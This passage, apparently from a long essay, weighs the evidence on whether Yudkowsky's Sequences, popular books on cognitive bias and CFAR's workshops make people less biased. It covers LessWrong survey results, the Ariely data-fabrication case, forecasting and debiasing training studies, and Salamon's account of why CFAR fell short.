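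Yudkowsky had warned against almost exactly this, using his mother as the example. Kahneman's hope seems more realistic in an office, where colleagues can answer back and will later see who was right, than in a political argument between strangers. But he offers no evidence that gossiping about bias improves people's own decisions.

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2011) give managers a more practical version in *Before You Make That Big Decision*. They tell executives that they cannot eliminate their own biases but can catch those of the teams that report to them, and they supply twelve questions for doing so. Some are for the executive to consider privately, such as whether the team stands to gain from its proposal or has fallen in love with it. Others are for the team. For example, if staff want to buy a company because the last purchase went well, the chief executive should ask about five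 other recent deals. Anyone short of information should ask what they would want to know if they had to decide again in a year.

The method requires the people who ask the questions to be independent of those who made the proposal, which makes it work in a company but hard to use at home. A schoolteacher deciding whether to finish a book has no review committee, and neither does an executive when the idea is his own.

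The evidence for procedures is stronger for hiring interviews than for corporate investment. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study by the consulting firm McKinsey of more than 1,000 large investments, in which organisations that worked to reduce bias earned returns up to seven percentage points higher. But well-run companies may be more likely both to check for bias and to invest well, and McKinsey sells advice on such matters. Kahneman designed a structured interview as a young officer in the Israeli army. The interviewer rated recruits on six traits separately and made an intuitive judgment only at the end, and the final score averaged these ratings together with the intuitive one. He told Duke, in *Deciding, Fast and Slow with Daniel Kahneman*, that he believed the army was still using the interview 68 years later. Structured interviews of this kind predict performance better than ordinary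 ones, though neither kind predicts it very well.

In his last book, *Noise* (2021), Kahneman and two co-authors extended the idea to other decisions under the name "decision hygiene". In a 2022 interview with Frueh, *Try to Design an Approach to Making a Judgment*, he conceded that "a fair amount of that is speculative". He said he was 80 when he thought of decision hygiene and didn't have the twenty years that the research needed. He also said that nothing since 2011 had changed his mind about individuals. He thought the successes some researchers had published were fairly minor.

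### What the disagreement with Yudkowsky rests on

Yudkowsky and Kahneman agree more than they seem to. Yudkowsky's second-order correction works like measuring the lines in an optical illusion, and he never claims that it will make the biased impression go away. The two disagree about whether people will notice a bias in time to correct it. Kahneman says people get no warning, whereas Yudkowsky thinks they get a faint one, the feeling that an explanation is slightly forced, and can learn to notice it.

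Yudkowsky and Kahneman both rely mainly on their own experience for this point. Yudkowsky has his story about the invented ambulance call. Kahneman reports that he never improved, but someone who becomes more alert to errors will notice more of them, and may wrongly conclude that he is making as many as ever. Kahneman also cheerfully admitted that temperament plays a part. When the journalist Ben Yagoda told him that he wanted to rid himself of his biases, Kahneman replied that he should at least try to talk Yagoda out of it.

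Yagoda's *The Cognitive Biases Tricking Your Brain* (2018) takes its case for training from Richard Nisbett, a psychologist at the University of Michigan. Nisbett's researchers telephoned students, pretending to conduct a survey about sport, and asked why some baseball players have a batting average of .450 early in the season although nobody finishes with one. About half of those who hadn't taken a statistics course gave reasons such as tired batters. The other half, and about 70 per cent of those who had taken the course, gave the right reason, which is that small samples produce extreme results. A player who succeeds 30 per cent of the time has about an 11 per cent chance of nine or more hits in his first twenty attempts, and practically no chance of keeping up that rate over five hundred.

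One strength of this test is that the students didn't know anyone was checking their statistics. But they were not assigned to the course at random, which is also a flaw in Bensinger's evidence on accounting courses. Nisbett also reports large gains over four years of university and among graduate students in psychology.

Nisbett suggested to Kahneman that they had been studying different things. Kahneman and Tversky picked hard problems that fooled even them, like the question about Linda, while Nisbett picked easier ones on which teaching makes a big difference. Yagoda took Nisbett's online course, then got a nearly perfect score on the test Nisbett gives to students. He still didn't believe he was cured, because nobody had tested him beforehand and he had known what each question was for. As Kahneman told him, there is no such cue in ordinary life, and "in the heat of argument the rules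 go out the window".

Nisbett's results are a serious objection to the claim that training is hopeless. They support Yudkowsky less than they first seem to, because people don't care what the answer to a question about batting averages is, and Yudkowsky's harder promise concerns beliefs they want to keep.

### Galef between the two

Galef co-founded and was president of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that tried to turn ideas from the LessWrong community into workshops. In *Julia Galef's The Scout Mindset*, deBoer notes that Galef doesn't openly present her book as part of that movement. But much of it will be familiar to Yudkowsky's readers, including the comparison of beliefs to a map, the use of degrees of confidence, and the advice to update beliefs in small steps.

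She began with a plan much like his. In her introduction, quoted in The Motte's *Book Review*, she recalls that in 2009 she expected to teach people probability, logic and cognitive biases and show how these applied to everyday life. After several years she decided that knowing how to reason wasn't enough, because people also have to want to see the truth.

In his *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that many people drifted away from the early rationalist blogs because "just learning that biases existed didn't really seem to help much". Of the fifty or so biases that Kahneman, Tversky and their successors found, he says, "forty-nine are cute quirks, and one is destroying civilization", and that one is confirmation bias. He adds that telling people to avoid it doesn't work either, even with many examples, and that Galef's answer is to work on emotions and identity.

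Alexander finds one set of tests newest, in which readers imagine the same question with their bias pointing the other way. Someone who defends a politician in a scandal should picture a politician of the other party doing the same thing. Someone who likes the present arrangement should imagine the alternative already in place and ask whether she would switch to the present one. Alexander tried this on American measurements and concluded that nobody in a metric country would want to adopt inches. He also caught himself planning revenge on Harvard for hosting a conference about the risks of home schooling, although he was supposed to believe in letting people discuss policies he disliked.

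Galef's "selective sceptic" test asks how credible the same evidence would seem if it supported the other side. This question reduced bias in the death penalty experiment, so it has better support than most of the advice in the seven works. Alexander complicates the test with a large, careful analysis that concluded telepathy exists. Most readers will reject it, although they would have welcomed the same analysis with the opposite result. That isn't necessarily bias. Suppose a reader gives telepathy odds of 1 to 10,000 and would let such an analysis shift those odds by a factor of 100 in either direction. A favourable analysis would bring them to 1 to 100, and an unfavourable one to 1 to 1,000,000. She would disbelieve in telepathy in both cases, but she would give both results equal weight, which is all the test can fairly require.

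The half of Galef's book about emotion includes an exercise much like Yudkowsky's *Leave a Line of Retreat*. She once spent a week telling herself that she needn't apologise to a friend. Then she asked how she would apologise if she had to, found that she could bear it, and saw at once that she should. Andy Matuschak, in his notes on *The Scout Mindset*, praises her for treating the causes of motivated reasoning as emotional, and says that writers on rationality often imagine people will think clearly once somebody explains their biases. That criticism is fair to much of the genre but not quite to Yudkowsky, whose exercise is about emotion too. Galef gives emotion a larger share of her work, though, and they also differ in tone, as Yudkowsky tells readers to think about whatever hurts most, while Galef looks for a way of coping that doesn't require a false belief.

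Alexander finds some of this "a little facile", since it can sound like advice to have true beliefs and feel good anyway. He also thinks that admitting mistakes is part of being a decent person, and that nobody learns to be one from a single book. He thinks Galef resorts to peer pressure, filling the last part of her book with people she plainly admires who changed their minds in public. One is an elderly Oxford zoologist who had argued for fifteen years that a structure in cells was an illusion. When a visitor's lecture proved otherwise, he walked to the front, shook the man's hand and thanked him. Alexander compares the effect to therapy, in which a patient starts to hear a sensible person's voice in her head. He says he knows Galef and thinks highly of her, so he is not a neutral judge.

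Stories are weak evidence for some of her claims. To show that founders needn't deceive themselves, she cites Jeff Bezos, who gave Amazon a 30 per cent chance of success, and Elon Musk, who gave SpaceX less than 10 per cent. Both companies survived, and to learn whether realism helps, we would also need to know how many realistic founders went bankrupt. Alexander adds Sam Bankman-Fried, who had put his own chances at 20 to 25 per cent. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. But she is partly claiming that self-deception isn't necessary, and a few successful exceptions are enough to show that.

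### Whether lists of biases help

Mike Caulfield, who teaches people to judge information online, objects to the popular practice of learning about biases from lists. *Memorizing Lists of Cognitive Biases Won't Help* is his response to someone who recommended bookmarking a list of more than 200 biases in order to think better. He accepts that biases are a good way to understand a mistake afterwards, but he jokes that the list itself explains why reading it won't work. He argues that a memorised list is likely to become "another weapon in your motivated reasoning arsenal".

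Caulfield's example is salience bias, the habit of paying most attention to whatever is striking. In personal life this is usually sensible. It fails when people judge a whole country, where there are more upsetting events than anyone can count and someone else chooses which ones they see. A person who has learned only the label may dismiss the separation of migrant families at the border as "the salience effect at work". Like Gigerenzer, he would rather teach people which rule of thumb suits which situation, and arrange their surroundings so that others can't exploit the rule.

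The objection fits Dobelli's book best. Dobelli says that before important decisions he takes out his list of errors and checks them off like a pilot, and that he leaves small decisions to intuition. Suppose each of 99 errors independently has a 5 per cent chance of seeming to apply to a good decision. The chance that at least one will seem to apply is over 99 per cent, so someone who dislikes the decision will almost always find a bias to blame, and someone who likes it can point to the 90 or more that don't apply. With Kahneman's twelve questions the chance is 46 per cent, which is still high, but the questions ask for information and so are harder to answer just by naming a bias.

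Caulfield's warning applies less to the Sequences. Yudkowsky had already given much the same warning, and most of his advice takes the form of something to do, such as taking the outside view. But a reader who remembers the names and forgets the procedures is in the position Caulfield describes. Yudkowsky coined many names, and a reader can easily dismiss an unwelcome argument by calling it a "fully general counterargument". *Crisis of Faith* is also partly a long list.

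Caulfield's other suggestion, about surroundings, points to a gap in the Sequences. Nearly all of Yudkowsky's remedies are changes to how a person thinks, whereas Ariely and Kahneman often advise changing the situation. For example, someone who eats too many biscuits could stop buying them instead of studying why she eats them.

### How far to trust the evidence

The bestsellers can also rest on unsound research, as Kahneman's chapter on priming showed. Ariely's case is more troubling because it involves fabricated data.

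In 2012 Ariely and four colleagues published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* claiming that people are more honest if they sign a declaration at the top of a form instead of at the bottom. One of its three experiments used mileage that customers had reported to a car insurer. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 10 per cent more, which suggested they were more honest, since lower mileage reduces premiums. In 2020 the same five researchers and two others reported that they could not reproduce the effect, and released the insurance data.

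Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who write the blog Data Colada, examined the file with a group of anonymous researchers and published *Evidence of Fraud in an Influential Field Experiment About Dishonesty* in August 2021. Real drivers' distances cluster around a typical value, but in this file they were spread about evenly from 0 to 50,000 miles, and none was higher. People often round a mileage when they copy it down, yet the later readings showed no rounding. About half of the earlier readings were in a different typeface, and these looked like copies of the other half with a random number of up to 1,000 miles added.

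Ariely and his co-authors agreed that the data were false, and the journal retracted the paper that September. Ariely was the only one of the five who had dealt with the insurer, The Hartford. He denied fabricating anything and said the problem must have arisen before the data reached him. The Hartford told NPR in 2023 that somebody had substantially changed its data after it handed them over. In 2024 Ariely said that an investigation by Duke University, his employer, had found no evidence that he falsified data or knowingly used false data. Nobody has publicly established who falsified the data.

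The paper came out four years after *Predictably Irrational*, so the book doesn't depend on it. But Ariely describes a related experiment in the book, in which students who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments did not cheat on a test. In 2018 a project led by Bruno Verschuere repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories with 5,786 people and found no sign that the reminder reduced cheating. Readers have more reason to doubt the book's chapters on honesty than its chapters on anchoring, an effect other researchers have often reproduced.

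Cognitive dissonance, the theory Tavris and Aronson rely on, has had a setback as well. It predicts that people who freely choose to write an essay against their own opinion will change their minds more than people who are told to write it. In 2024, 39 laboratories repeated a classic test of this prediction with nearly 5,000 people. Both groups moved towards what they had written, but freedom of choice made no difference. The court cases in their book don't depend on that experiment, because prosecutors have kept insisting that a man was guilty after DNA evidence cleared him, whatever the correct explanation.

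### What the popular books do better

The bestsellers are shorter. Kahneman's argument ends before page 480 and Galef's book has fifteen chapters, while the Sequences contain 333 essays. Length matters in a book of advice because a reader who gives up after fifty essays on evidence may never reach the ones on cherished beliefs. Dobelli, however, is too brief. His three-page chapters have room to name an error and tell a story about it, but little room to ask whether the experiment was any good.

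Editors also made the popular books easier to use. Each of Kahneman's chapters builds on the ones before it. He includes about fifty pages of notes and reprints two of the original papers, so doubtful readers can check his claims. Tavris and Aronson have published revised editions of their book, most recently in 2020.

Trade publishers don't send manuscripts to referees as journals do, so expert review of these books is less thorough than readers may think. Dobelli's prominence drew an accusation from Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, that he had copied from an unpublished manuscript. The better books are by people who work in the field and whose colleagues will check their work in public. Kahneman, Tavris and Aronson, and Pinker all trained as psychologists, and most of the studies they describe had already been reviewed by a journal. Other researchers publicly checked Kahneman's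 chapter on priming, but the Sequences as a whole have not had that kind of scrutiny.

Kahneman is also better at letting readers catch themselves in a mistake. He and Tversky printed the full text of their questions in their papers, and he thinks this did more to persuade economists and philosophers than a table of results could have. Sceptics who read only that other people had gone wrong would have blamed careless undergraduates. In the book he asks the question about Steve, with farmers in place of salespeople, and lets readers answer before mentioning that the United States has more than 20 male farmers for every male librarian. Yudkowsky more often describes an experiment and its result together, so readers have no chance to make the mistake themselves.

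Galef goes further and includes a quiz in which readers state how sure they are of each answer. A well-calibrated person who is 90 per cent sure of each of ten answers would get six or fewer right only about one time in eighty. A reader who scores that low learns something about her own judgment that she could not learn from a description of overconfidence.

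## Whether readers and workshop participants become less biased

LessWrong has surveyed its users in most years since 2009, and these surveys are the closest thing to a test of whether people who read the Sequences become less biased. The 2012 survey is the most useful for this purpose because CFAR added five questions from published experiments on bias. The 1,101 people who answered at least one of these questions did better than the people in the original experiments, and the users most involved with the site did better than the least involved.

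### Five questions in 2012

The hardest question was a short puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is a married person looking at George. If she isn't, Jack is a married person looking at her. Most people answer that there is no way to tell, because they aren't told whether Anne is married and don't work through both possibilities.

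When the psychologists Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich gave the puzzle to students at a large Canadian university, 13 per cent got it right, compared with 46 per cent on LessWrong. CFAR also ranked LessWrong users by involvement, based on how much they used the site, how long they had been there, how much of the Sequences they had read, how many points other users had given them, and how often they went to meetups. The table compares the top and bottom thirds of this ranking.

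| Question | Earlier participants | Least involved third | Most involved third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, Anne and George: right answer | 13% | 31% | 58% |
| Two hospitals: right answer | 22% | 75% | 93% |
| $55 today or $75 in 60 days: chose to wait | about 47% | 90% | 93% |
| Migraine drugs: resisted the decoy | no figure | 44% | 57% |
| Redwood: effect of a random number on guesses (slope) | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

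In the hospital question, one hospital has 45 births a day and another has 15, and respondents choose which has more days in a year when over 60 per cent of the babies are girls. The answer is the smaller hospital, with about 55 such days against about 25 at the larger one, because small samples stray further from the average. CFAR learned little about involvement from the question about money, because nearly everybody on LessWrong preferred to wait.

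The migraine question resembles Ariely's experiment with magazine subscriptions. Drug A prevents 70 headaches a year and costs $350, and drug B prevents 50 and costs $100. Drug C is a decoy that makes B look better, because it costs the same as B but prevents only 40. Involved users chose A more often, which CFAR took as a sign that the decoy affected them less. But CFAR didn't ask anyone the question without drug C, so it couldn't measure the decoy's effect. The involved users may just have calculated that A was worth the extra money. It costs $250 more than B and prevents 20 more three-hour headaches a year, so it is the better choice for anyone who would pay more than about $4.17 to avoid an hour of migraine.

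For the last question, users drew a random number between 0 and 999, said whether the world's tallest redwood was more or less than that many feet high, and then guessed its height. Among Americans, a number 100 higher raised the guess by 14 feet on average, a slope of 0.14. The slope in the original experiment was 0.55, but comparing the two overstates how well LessWrong users resisted anchoring, because the original researchers made it less plain that the number was arbitrary. In experiments where the number was openly random, the slope was around 0.3. Involved users were no less anchored than the others, although they were the most likely to have read Yudkowsky's essay on anchoring.

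CFAR also combined the first four questions and counted how often people gave the less biased answer. People who had read nearly all of the Sequences gave it 75 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for those who had read about half and 57 per cent for those who had never heard of the Sequences.

### Selection, familiarity and effort

The essays may have caused none of this difference. People who finish 333 essays on reasoning were probably unusual before they started. Suppose careful users give the less biased answer 80 per cent of the time and other users give it 55 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of those who read nearly all the essays are careful, but only 8 per cent of those who never heard of them are, the two groups will score 75 and 57 per cent, as they did in the survey, even if nobody learned anything from the essays.

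That would take a lot of sorting, so selection may not account for the whole gap. But some of the gap looks more like selection than learning. People who had read less than a quarter of the Sequences scored 64 per cent, 7 points above those who had never heard of them, and those who had read about a quarter scored no higher.

CFAR tried to rule out intelligence as the explanation by controlling for users' reported IQ and university admissions scores. On the puzzle about Anne, the gap between the most and least involved users shrank only from 27 points to 24. This is good evidence that intelligence alone doesn't explain the pattern, but test scores don't measure a taste for trick questions or a habit of checking one's answers, and people with either trait could be drawn to LessWrong.

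Familiarity with the questions is another possible explanation. CFAR preferred biases that LessWrong hadn't discussed in detail, but people who enjoy essays on bias tend to read about it elsewhere too, and they may have seen the hospital question before. Even those who hadn't could recognise the kind of question and look for the catch. Kahneman made the same point about Yagoda's test scores, noting that ordinary problems come with no such cue.

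Involved users may also have tried harder, since the survey had no time limit. One user tested this by counting skipped questions, assuming that hasty people skip more. People who solved the puzzle skipped 16.7 questions on average, and people who got it wrong skipped 17.7, a difference that could be due to chance. The test is weak because someone could answer every question and still rush through the puzzle.

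An experiment would deal with all three problems. Researchers could randomly assign half of a few hundred volunteers to read the Sequences and later test everyone on questions they had not seen before. Nobody appears to have done this, perhaps because few volunteers would read all 333 essays.

### Calibration

Calibration requires a person to judge how likely each of her answers is to be right, so recognising a trick question doesn't help. The surveys tested calibration by asking users factual questions and how sure they were of each answer. Scott Alexander, who then ran the surveys, was scathing about the scores in *2014 Survey Results*. On the tenth question, people who were 50 per cent sure were right 13 per cent of the time, and people who were completely sure were right 44 per cent of the time. He thought users were far too confident on the hard questions and not confident enough on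 the easy ones, and that veterans did no better than newcomers. He wrote that a little training improves calibration quickly, so most users must be neglecting the basics of rationality.

Another user spotted a flaw in the analysis. Suppose a coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, and before each of a hundred flips someone predicts heads with 80 per cent confidence, which is the best anyone could do. If the flips are then sorted by result, the predictor looks underconfident on the eighty heads, where every prediction was right, and overconfident on the twenty tails, where every prediction was wrong. Labelling quiz questions easy or hard by how many people got them right causes the same problem.

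Asking a thousand people a single question is a poor test of overconfidence, because they may share a mistake that makes the whole group look overconfident. In one survey, at least three quarters of users put Thomas Bayes's birth almost a decade or more too late. A commenter suggested that they knew roughly when his famous essay came out and assumed he was in his thirties at the time. The essay appeared after his death, when he would have been 62.

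The researcher who had analysed CFAR's 2012 questions therefore pooled all ten calibration questions from 2014. On average, users were 47.9 per cent confident and right 44.0 per cent of the time. Those with at least 1,000 points from other users were 49.8 per cent confident and right 48.3 per cent of the time. Removing one question about a video game closed nearly all of the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. In this analysis, veterans were indeed better calibrated than newcomers, and neither group did badly.

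A critic objected that averages hide errors that cancel out. The researcher replied that he had also compared confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence and found much the same result. Ten questions are very few, but the conclusion that LessWrong's readers are badly calibrated relied on a faulty method, and the pooled figures suggest slight overconfidence.

The later surveys are harder to interpret because far fewer people answered. *2023 survey results* (2024) gives 3,083 respondents in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 558 in 2023. The remaining respondents are probably the most committed users, so a change in the scores may only reflect a change in who answers. A commenter on one of the recent surveys was tempted to pay for a sample of ordinary people, because nobody knew what normal calibration on those questions looked like. Without such a sample, the scores show how well users did on a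 particular quiz, not whether reading essays helped them.

### A year after a workshop

At CFAR's workshops, about 25 people lived together for about four days, took classes on techniques and practised them on problems from their own lives. *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015) followed people who attended between February 2014 and April 2015. Of the 196 who filled in a survey about a week before their workshop, 135 filled in another about a year later.

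Many of their answers had improved. Happiness rose by 0.19 standard deviations and conscientiousness by 0.24. A gain of 0.24 is enough to move an average participant to about the 59th percentile of the group before the workshop. The largest gain, 0.45, was on questions about planning and finishing projects. Income and hours of work didn't change. Of the 24 results in Keys's summary table, 13 were statistically significant improvements. Chance alone would produce about one significant result, so it doesn't explain the gains as a whole.

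It is less clear that the workshops caused the gains, because there was no control group. Keys, who worked for CFAR, checked several other explanations. Most of these traits don't rise much with age in people's twenties. If people had been improving steadily anyway, those surveyed again after fifteen months would have improved more than those surveyed after six, but they had not. If the 61 people who never replied hadn't changed, the gains would be about 69 per cent as large, but chasing up the missing people from the last two workshops left the average gain the same.

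Keys had less evidence on whether people sign up when their lives are going badly and would have recovered anyway. He asked five CFAR staff members, whose average guess was that participants arrive when their lives are going slightly better than usual. Nearly all the measures were self-reported. Keys gives less weight to the gains in planning for obstacles and in finding emotions helpful, because the workshops teach people that these are good things to report. He was also collecting reports from two friends of each participant, which would be a better check.

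The study found no significant change in biases, but it had little chance of detecting one. Keys gave each bias test to half of the participants before the workshop and to the other half a year later, so that people wouldn't remember the questions. On anchoring, calibration and the framing of choices, the participants as a whole showed no significant bias in the first place, so there was no clear bias for a workshop to reduce. On the puzzle about Anne, 34 per cent of those who saw it beforehand were right, against 43 per cent of those who saw it afterwards. If the workshops did raise the success rate by that much, a study of this size would have had less than a one in five chance of detecting it. Keys says that people's "epistemics", meaning how well they form beliefs, were not a focus of the study. That is a surprising gap for an organisation devoted to rationality, though accurate belief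 is much harder to measure than happiness.

CFAR had run a small randomized trial earlier, in 2012. It chose at random which of 32 applicants to admit to its first workshops, and 15 attended while 17 served as a control group. A year later, income, happiness and exercise had not visibly improved. Keys mentions significant gains in emotional stability and in people's belief that they can solve their problems, but warns that testing so many measures on so few people raises the risk of false positives. With groups this small, a benefit would have to be about one standard deviation for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and very few courses of any kind have an effect that large.

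CFAR also interviewed the applicants beforehand and tried to score how rationally they discussed intellectual topics, but dropped the measure because the scores were unreliable. CFAR had not written up the trial when the 2015 study appeared, and a member of the control group complained that this made the new results harder to trust. Keys agreed that not publishing it had been a mistake.

### Training that researchers have tested

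Psychologists outside the community have run stronger tests. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues published two experiments, funded by a US intelligence research agency, in which people either played a computer game about biases or watched an instructional video. The first experiment covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot and the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character. The second covered anchoring, judging by resemblance, and assuming that others think like oneself. The game reduced bias scores by at least 32 per cent immediately and at least 24 per cent two months or more later. The video reduced them by at least 19 per cent at both times.

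The game gave people practice and feedback, which probably explains its larger effect. The Sequences are closer to the video, since readers get an explanation but no personal feedback. If essays work about as well as the video did, careful readers could expect a modest reduction in the biases the essays cover, lasting some months.

People in these experiments knew what the researchers were testing. In 2019, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge tried to remove that cue. They trained 290 graduate students with the game, some before and some after a class exercise that seemed unrelated. The exercise was an existing business case about whether to enter a car race, modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on a cold morning. Its data seem to show no link between cold weather and engine failure unless students also consider the races in which the engine held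 up. Students who had already been trained were clearly less likely to choose the option that the obvious but incomplete evidence favoured. This is the best evidence that training against bias carries over to a decision where nobody mentions bias. But the study used only one case, the class timetable rather than random assignment determined who trained first, and two of the three researchers had helped develop the training.

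Tests of forecasting training avoid a different problem, that participants may have seen the answers before, because the events haven't happened yet. Between 2011 and 2015 Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues ran a team in a tournament, also for American intelligence, in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of world events, such as whether a government would fall by a certain date. The researchers randomly chose some volunteers for a short tutorial, which covered several things that Yudkowsky's readers would recognise, such as starting from how often similar events happen and adjusting as news arrives.

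The tutorial took less than an hour. In each of the four years, people who took it scored 6 to 11 per cent better than those who didn't, and the benefit lasted through a forecasting season of several months. Scores were the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower was better. A 10 per cent improvement is roughly the difference between a forecaster who says 72 per cent and is right 72 per cent of the time, and one who says 76 per cent and is right 76 per cent of the time. That is a small gain on any single forecast, but worthwhile for an hour's reading.

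These studies weaken Kahneman's claim that successes in training individuals have been minor, at least for specific skills. None of them tested the Sequences, though, and almost no participants had to give up a belief they were attached to. A 2021 review by Hans Korteling and colleagues found only twelve adequate studies that tested whether the benefits of such training lasted at least two weeks, and only one of these tested whether they carried over to a different kind of task.

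### Whether bias is what holds people back

Even if training works, it may address the wrong problem. Scott Alexander raised this possibility in his April 2009 essay "Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great", which began the argument about *Crisis of Faith*. By extreme rationality he meant whatever LessWrong taught beyond the good sense of an ordinary educated person. He said it had given him a great deal of clarity but hardly any practical benefit, and he guessed that in most areas of life its correlation with success was nearer to 0.1 than to 1. At a correlation of 0.1, someone better at it than 84 per cent of people would on average be at about the 54th percentile for success.

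He thought the main obstacle was akrasia, the failure to do what one has already decided to do. He compared it to the ingredient that runs out first in a chemical reaction, after which adding more of the others makes no difference. Someone who knows he should look for a better job but never does won't gain much from a more accurate estimate of his chances.

In *What are the optimal biases to overcome?* (August 2012), the programmer and activist Aaron Swartz argued that people study the wrong errors because of how researchers chose them. He said Kahneman and Tversky wanted to prove to other academics that people are irrational, so they chose biases that were easy to prove rather than the ones that do the most harm. No economist could call it rational, for example, when a roulette wheel affected people's guesses about African countries. Students of bias then learned to avoid these errors and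 did well on tests that used the same experiments. Swartz thought people usually fail to get what they want because of something ordinary, like procrastination or fear.

Swartz's example was Yudkowsky. The nonprofit Yudkowsky founded had struggled for years until Luke Muehlhauser became its director, and Yudkowsky agreed that Muehlhauser had done more for Yudkowsky's goals than Yudkowsky had. Swartz wrote that Muehlhauser had bought *Nonprofits for Dummies* and done what it recommended, but was no better at avoiding the standard biases and was still learning techniques from Yudkowsky.

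The anecdote partly supports the other side. Muehlhauser called Yudkowsky's failure to do these things "a gap in general rationality", and looking up how other people run a nonprofit is close to the outside view that Yudkowsky recommends in *Planning Fallacy*. So Yudkowsky may not have applied his own advice to his organisation, which would be a criticism of how well the advice sticks, not of its content.

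There is also some evidence that the textbook errors matter in everyday life. In 2007 Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff gave 360 people in the Pittsburgh area a set of reasoning tests, including tests of framing, overconfidence and sunk costs, and a list of bad outcomes that people can often avoid, from bounced cheques to eviction. People who reasoned better reported fewer of these outcomes, even after the researchers allowed for differences in cognitive ability. This suggests that the tests measure more than skill at puzzles, but the link was modest and might exist only because careful people score higher and also avoid more bad outcomes.

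CFAR's figures fit Swartz's view fairly well. Participants reported gains in planning, motivation and getting things done, the everyday problems he had in mind, but the study couldn't show whether their biases had changed. A workshop may therefore be worth attending even if it doesn't make anyone less biased, but anyone who claims that the Sequences improve people's beliefs still needs other evidence. Yudkowsky also cared about more than personal success, and common sense and *For Dummies* books are less useful for a question like the risks of AI.

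### Why the workshops fell short

Anna Salamon, who answered Alexander in 2009 with the post "Extreme Rationality: It Could Be Great", co-founded CFAR in 2012. By 2020 it had run about sixty retreats for close to two thousand people. In *Comment reply*, which she labels "personal guesswork", she concludes that CFAR made less progress than she had hoped towards an art of rationality that helps with hard problems.

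One is that it is very hard to tell which techniques work, because a technique that changes how people think also changes the judgment they would use to notice that it had gone wrong. She has met several adults who decided as children never to be angry, so that they wouldn't turn out like an angry parent, but who only lost touch with their anger. Adults rarely make that mistake, but she thinks many other questions about the mind are just as tricky.

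Salamon also thinks that people's motives got in the way. Participants wanted to seem impressive or to belong, instructors wanted influence, and she herself wanted people to work on the risks of AI. Her example is "internal double crux", a technique in which people hold a dialogue between their abstract beliefs and their gut expectations until the two agree. She developed it partly from the way mathematicians reread a proof until the result seems obvious. But she admits that it was prominent in some workshops largely because it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously.

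She once used it with a man she calls Bob, who had burnt out doing AI safety work. After the session he happily reported that he was no longer worried about this. He returned to the work and burnt out again about a year later. From several cases like his, she suspects that the technique often helped people argue themselves out of correct doubts. Yudkowsky's clever arguer works in much the same way, and here a rationality instructor had supplied the method.

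Salamon's third reason is that CFAR rarely tested its techniques on real tasks. A class stayed in the programme if the staff found it convincing and the students liked it and seemed to change. Staff gave much less weight to whether it helped anybody solve a difficult problem, partly because checking is slow and the results may disappoint. She adds that in many parts of life it is easier to feel progress by persuading oneself or others than by understanding or building something. Work on AI safety didn't provide a test either, because nobody could tell soon enough whether a technique had helped.

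This is the most useful part of her account, and the research on forecasting supports it. Tournament forecasts are scored against what happens, usually within months, so the scores would show if a flattering tutorial didn't help. Salamon's other reasons are harder to check, and she is explaining her own organisation's failings from memory. Other people involved thought CFAR had done better than she suggests, and she agrees that many participants gained friendships and useful skills.

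In 2025, Salamon announced in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* that CFAR would restart its workshops after about five years without regular ones. CFAR held a pilot in California that November and scheduled another near Austin, Texas, for January 2026, at $2,000 to $5,000 a person depending on income. The programme kept many of the old classes and added material on craftsmanship and on testing ideas against results. Salamon wanted it to feel more like a convention of hobbyists, with instructors who claim less authority over participants. She advised people with a history of mania or psychosis not to attend, or to consult a psychiatrist first.

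A former instructor who worked at CFAR for three years until 2019 replied that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going. He said that some staff members had their own, often undisclosed, agendas and didn't reliably put participants' interests first. He thought this had not been a problem for at least 95 per cent of participants, but that people who spend days rethinking their lives among strangers are vulnerable and need more care than he expected the new team to provide. He gave no details, and another commenter objected that this made the accusation impossible to answer. Salamon denied that staff had fallen short of ordinary honesty and care towards participants. But she accepted that the workshops had sometimes distorted how groups thought, and suspected that some people had come away with subtle, hard-to-notice damage.

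*My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, a participant's account, estimates that a small local group working through the same materials might get 20 per cent of the benefit, and attributes the rest to the emotional connection of spending several days together. If that is right, a survey a year later could find participants happier even if the techniques did nothing. Salamon's announcement ends with a list of unsolved puzzles, including what to ask participants to find out whether the workshops help.

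## Criticism of the writing style and of the community around it

Some critics object to the Sequences because they are long and odd to read. Others don't object to the prose but think Yudkowsky is far too sure of himself, or that the community around his essays became something like a cult.

### Parables, dialogues and new words

In its blurb, MIRI describes the book as a mix of "fables, argumentative essays, and personal vignettes". The fables let Yudkowsky explain abstract ideas without technical vocabulary. In "The Simple Truth", a shepherd drops a pebble into a bucket for each sheep that leaves the fold and takes one out for each that returns, so at dusk he knows whether any are missing. The bucket works because the pebbles in it match the sheep still outside, and Yudkowsky thinks beliefs are true in much the same way. The story also includes a visitor who insists that beliefs create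 reality and eventually steps off a cliff.

Yudkowsky uses invented dialogues to answer objections at the moment readers are likely to think of them. One recurring character, Jeffreyssai, teaches reasoning in an imagined future and is appalled that scientists once thought it acceptable to spend thirty years on a problem.

Yudkowsky also names mistakes so that readers can spot them quickly. An "applause light" is a sentence that only wins approval, such as "We must balance the risks against the opportunities." He tests such a sentence by reversing it. Hardly anybody would say that we shouldn't balance them, so the original sentence gives the audience no new information.

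Yudkowsky links heavily between essays because he thinks people underestimate how many steps separate what they know from what a listener knows, a gap he calls "inferential distance". So he explained about one step per essay and linked back to the earlier ones. For instance, many of the components listed in *Crisis of Faith* link to separate essays.

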